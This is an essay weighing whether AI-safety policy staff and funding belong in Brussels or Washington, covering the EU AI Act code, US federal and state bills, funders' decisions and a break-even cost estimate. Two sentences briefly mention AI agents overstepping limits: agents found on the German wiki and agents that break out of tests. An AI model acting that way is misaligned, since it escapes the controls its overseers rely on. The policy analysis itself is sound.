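In early 2025, the AI Act was the only law about to impose duties on the developers of frontier models because of catastrophic risk. Policy staff in Brussels could influence rules that had a starting date, while their colleagues in Washington were writing proposals for a government that didn't want them. The EU's duties were the only ones of this kind in effect for just five months, until California's law took effect in January 2026. But the Commission has stronger powers than California's attorney general, since it can inspect a model and restrict its sale. The legal argument for having policy staff in Brussels is therefore still good if the Commission uses these powers.

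After the reversal, policy staff in Washington could do nothing more to win new safety rules, but they could still oppose attempts to block state laws. Had the moratorium passed in July 2025, California's law might never have taken effect, so a few people working against the moratorium could have protected more than they could have added to the code. The groups that fought it were already in Washington and had the right contacts, whereas a European who knew nobody in the Senate would have been little help. Europeans without American ties therefore had reason to look for work at home, but the lack of progress on new rules was a poor reason for Americans to leave.

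Another argument for more staff is that few people worked on these questions in Brussels. Several current and former Commission staff made this argument in *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written in early 2026. They belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplies many of the AI safety field's workers and donors. They guess that about two dozen effective altruists work in all the EU institutions, with one or two in most of the policy areas they discuss, which include AI safety. The Commission alone has about 32,000 staff.

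The commenter who thought the field was over-represented in the EU was counting safety organisations and the code's chairs, while the officials were counting colleagues inside the institutions. Both can be right, in which case Brussels had enough advocates but too few officials. The Commission authors draw the same conclusion. They think one more person often does more good in the civil service than in outside advocacy, partly because whoever would otherwise get the job probably has other priorities.

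They had an interest in saying so, since they were recruiting. Membership of a movement is also a bad measure of competence. One reader replied that the Commission's health and environment departments had employed people with similar ideals for decades, whether or not they had heard of effective altruism. Most of the AI Office's safety team could be excellent at reading a model report without belonging to the safety field, and the shortage that matters is of people with that skill.

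The last reason is that the work continues after a law passes. Companies revise their frameworks, file a model report for each new model and argue about what counts as an incident, and the code will need updating. The European AI & Society Fund told donors in *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) that "the job is not done" on EU regulation, and that having to defend existing laws against the Omnibus had kept its grantees from developing plans of their own. Those grantees work mostly on rights, but a safety organisation with two people in Brussels has the same problem.

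One objection to this is that the AI Office needs experts on its own staff, and an advocacy group can't put them there. Outsiders can still do some things the office can't or won't. For example, outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. This is a reason to keep some experts outside government, but not to add a large number of new ones.

### Reasons to send people elsewhere

Most of the leading developers are American, and only the US government can stop them from building a model. In spring 2025, an EU citizen made a blunt version of this argument on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and saw little value in EU-specific rules such as the code. In the writer's view, companies in a fast race for artificial general intelligence would care more about computing power and energy than money, so losing the European market would not change their behaviour.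 If advanced AI proved hard to make safe, they would leave Europe or withhold their best models and build something dangerous anyway. If it were easy, the rest of the world would benefit while Europe fell behind.

Both outcomes start with the companies leaving Europe, and so far most have stayed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the author expected to be unmoved, signed the code a few months later. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what companies would do near the end of a race. A company that accepts some paperwork in 2026 might still leave Europe once it thinks a decisive advantage is within reach.

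The strength of the argument depends on how one expects AI to develop. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* applies this idea to the Brussels effect. If progress takes decades and companies earn their money from customers worldwide, a regulator that controls a large market has a lot of influence. If a government-backed project makes the same progress in a year or two, the regulator may have none. A safety organisation that expects the second case should prefer Washington, even if it can do very little there now. One that is unsure has reason to keep staff in both Washington and Brussels.

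Opponents of hiring in Europe could add that the EU might give up its rules under US trade pressure. After the EU–US trade deal of 2025, the US Commerce Secretary didn't rule out more talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies", according to Chatham House. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 American lawmakers asked Trump to open a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to tariffs, into two EU laws on digital markets and online platforms. Trump announced an investigation of the EU the same month, complaining of unfair fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. In late November, the State Department restated its opposition to a European digital tax, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

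None of these disputes is about the safety chapter. The US government has so far cared more about fines, taxes and market power than about risk assessments for frontier models. The Omnibus did delay the high-risk rules, but it set fixed new dates that don't depend on when technical standards are ready, and The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension.

The Commission could still give way without changing any law, by accepting weak justifications from American companies. More staff would help only if they could make that harder. Officials who document flaws in a company's risk assessment make it awkward for their superiors to ignore them, and advocates can embarrass the Commission if it stays silent for long. But a think tank with two employees won't stop heads of government who decide to trade lenient enforcement for lower tariffs.

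There is also a case for working in the United States when legislation there is stalled. Legislative staff have time to talk, few other groups compete for their attention, and a bill drafted in a quiet year is ready when a majority wants one. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, shows how fast lawmakers' positions can change. In June 2026, its two sponsors published a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). By November, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues also report a new bipartisan AI safety caucus and a proposal from a group of business leaders to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically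 risky models.

The election contributed far more to this than advocates did. Groundwork also loses value quickly in this field, since staff change jobs and a proposal from early 2025 may not cover agents that break out of tests. But the argument, which depended only on a known election date and a willingness to wait, has held up better than most people would have expected in March 2025.

State legislatures could pass binding rules without waiting for Congress. Three states have passed laws, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

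Congress could override these laws, and even defenders of state authority would let it take over the area that safety organisations care about most. Fiefia wants the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the National Governors Association wants federal oversight of risks of national and international scope, while states keep control over how people use AI (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The state laws may therefore be temporary, but they could still be useful if Congress copies the strongest of them, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested on the same panel as Fiefia.

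Together, these arguments make a good case for spending more in the United States from 2026 on. They don't show that anybody should have left Brussels in 2025, when the duties were about to begin and the political opening in Washington was at least twenty months away.

### Drafting, enforcement and national capitals

"Policy staff in Europe" covers jobs whose value peaked at different times.

| Work | When one more person mattered most | What that person could influence | Who could do it |
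|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | October 2024 to March 2025 | Wording, while the chairs were still reading comments | Someone who can turn research on AI into legal text within two weeks |
| National capitals | November 2025 to mid-2026, during the Omnibus negotiations | A government's position on delays and exemptions | Someone who speaks the language and knows the ministry |
| Enforcement | From August 2026 | Whether the AI Office accepts a company's reasoning | Someone who understands model testing, ideally an official |

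National governments vote on changes to the AI Act, help decide the AI Office's budget, and face the consequences if Washington retaliates, though they don't enforce the rules on frontier models. The European AI & Society Fund says its grants made coalitions in Germany, Italy, Spain, France, Greece and Ireland noticeably stronger, but this is its assessment of its own grants. *AI preparedness*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends action at both EU and national level because neither the Commission nor the member states could carry out all its proposals alone. Safety organisations with tiny Brussels teams have seldom had staff to spare for work in six national capitals.

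A person who joined in spring 2025 would therefore have missed the drafting, then waited about six months for the Omnibus and more than a year for enforcement. The wait could still have been useful, because it takes time to learn how an institution works and to become someone officials call. But an organisation that could fund only one extra year of work should have started it in early 2026.

### Why a good average doesn't justify another hire

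Suppose the first three people working on the code each achieved 10 units of improvement by catching the worst problems. The next four achieved 4 each, because they partly repeated the same points, and any further person would add 1. If a new hire in Sacramento would add 3, the organisation should hire there, even though its seven people in Brussels averaged 6.6 each.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has long tried to spend so that the last dollar in each area does about the same amount of good. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that otherwise it should move money to the better area. But he also writes that many of its best grants were far above its bar for funding and existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped to build an organisation. Comparing the next dollar in Brussels with the next dollar in Washington leaves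 out such options, for example a new European group that specialises in checking model reports.

The next person hired can also be more useful than the average one. If the AI Office has fifteen lawyers and nobody who can tell whether a biological risk test was any good, one biologist could make all the lawyers more useful. We can't judge the value of such a hire from how useful it was to comment on drafts of the code, because that is a different job.

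### Who can move

Money is easier to move across the Atlantic than policy staff. Jobs in the EU institutions are generally open only to EU citizens, so an American who lost hope in Washington in 2025 couldn't simply join the AI Office. EU citizens couldn't join quickly either, because the main entry-level competition for permanent officials, last opened in 2019, didn't open again until February 2026. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* estimated that about 5% of applicants would reach the reserve list and about a third of those would get a job, an overall chance of less than 2%.

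Temporary posts are more realistic, especially the contract jobs that the AI Office advertises. Many others are never publicly advertised. Most young staff start with a five-month traineeship, after which perhaps 10% to 20% get to stay. Reportedly, influence depends much more on being in the right unit than on rank, outsiders find it hard to tell which unit that is, and a first post tends to determine later ones. An organisation can't count on placing someone in the AI safety team just because that team is short of staff.

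Europeans who want to move into US policy work face immigration rules and security checks. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, an older guide, suggests that national security drives much of US AI policy. It says that dual citizenship and earlier work for another government, among other things, can count against an applicant, and that the path is most promising for British nationals. So a few years at the Commission could make it harder to work for the US government later.

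Language and contacts also make it hard to move staff between Europe and the US. Someone who knows the French finance ministry isn't much use in Albany, and a former Senate aide can't easily lobby in Berlin. Research skills transfer more easily, so a specialist in testing models for dangerous capabilities could advise regulators in both places. In 2025, most other people were in practice choosing between jobs on their own side of the Atlantic.

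### What funders decided

The largest published change in Coefficient Giving's AI spending was in technical AI safety research, rather than in Brussels or Washington. Its grants for this research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger explained the increase by saying that more capable models had made experiments more useful, so money and talent had become the main bottlenecks.

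Coefficient Giving's clearest decision on policy favoured the United States. In July 2026, it hired Caleb Watney, who had co-founded a Washington think tank, to build a separate team for US AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run that portfolio, renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy" (Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026)). Four months before the midterms, Watney wrote of having "well-vetted ideas on the shelf", which sums up the argument for groundwork.

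The change doesn't mean Coefficient Giving gave up on Europe. Muehlhauser's team may now have more time for other countries, and an earlier call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026 was open to applicants worldwide (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). But the US work is on a much larger scale. Each new grantmaker on the US team should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

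By comparison, the European AI & Society Fund gave out €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals (its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, 2026). Its partners have since pledged €10 million, according to the title of its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. If that has to cover the fund's entire 2026–2030 strategy, it comes to €2 million a year. A single American grantmaker could spend several times that, and most of the European money will go to groups with concerns other than catastrophic risk.

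The Brussels organisations seem to be holding steady. The Centre for Future Generations covered nearly a quarter of its 2025 spending from reserves and plans to stay at its present size while it looks for new donors. It calls the EU the "best available lever" for overseeing new technologies, but not the only one. The Future Society was still recruiting for its European team in September 2026, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

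These choices fit the view that Europe needed to keep its policy staff and that new money could do more in America. They are weak evidence for that view, because funders' choices also depend on their own staff's expertise.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the cost range and the advocates' share of influence. One point is a reduction of one in a million in the chance of a global catastrophe, and €1 million is assumed to buy one point in the best alternative use, such as policy work in the United States.

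Work on the code cost about €2.1 million, so it had to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2.1 points to break even. If advocates caused 15% of what the safety chapter added, and the benefits are spread evenly over the text, those additions must reduce the risk by at least 14 points (2.1 divided by 0.15). For someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, or 10,000 points, that is about a seven-hundredth of the total risk. The requirement ranges from 1.7 points, with the lowest cost and the highest share for advocates, to 210, with the highest cost and the lowest share.

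Suppose that the chapter's additions are worth 100 points, or a hundredth of a 1% risk. The table shows what the advocates' past work achieved, and how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Points per €1 million | Better than the alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of €2.1 million, share of 15% | 7.1 | Yes |
| Cost of €6.3 million | 2.4 | Yes |
| Share of 3% | 1.4 | Yes |
| Cost of €6.3 million and share of 3% | 0.5 | No |
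| Additions worth only 10 points, because the AI Office is passive | 0.7 | No |
| Alternative buys 10 points per €1 million | 7.1 | No |

Whether Europe deserved more or less policy staff depends on the value of the chapter and of the American alternative, and nobody has measured either. The cost and the share don't change the answer on their own.

An additional person only needs to be about a seventh as productive as the average so far to be worth the cost. A year of work costs €150,000 and so has to yield 0.15 points, whereas the 14 years of past work yielded 15 points, or about 1.1 per year. Somebody who arrived in May 2025 to comment on drafts would still have fallen short, because there were no more drafts to comment on.

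Suppose the chapter's additions are worth 100 points if the AI Office enforces them strictly and 10 if it is passive. To add 0.15 points, one more person has to raise the chance of strict enforcement by about one in 600 (0.15 divided by the 90-point difference). An official who reads model reports and can recommend rejecting one could plausibly do that in a year, but it is doubtful that another advocate who signs the same letters as the existing ones could.

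If American work produced ten points per €1 million instead of one, the new person in Brussels would have to raise the chance by one in 60, which is a lot to expect of anyone. American work would be that good if, for example, a federal law were worth 1,000 points and €1 million made it one percentage point more likely to pass. In March 2025, with a hostile president and Congress, even a tenth of that effect would have been an optimistic estimate. After the 2026 midterms, the full effect is at least conceivable. On these numbers, a person who could work equally well in either place should have chosen European enforcement in 2025 and might reasonably choose Washington now, but very few people could work equally well in both.
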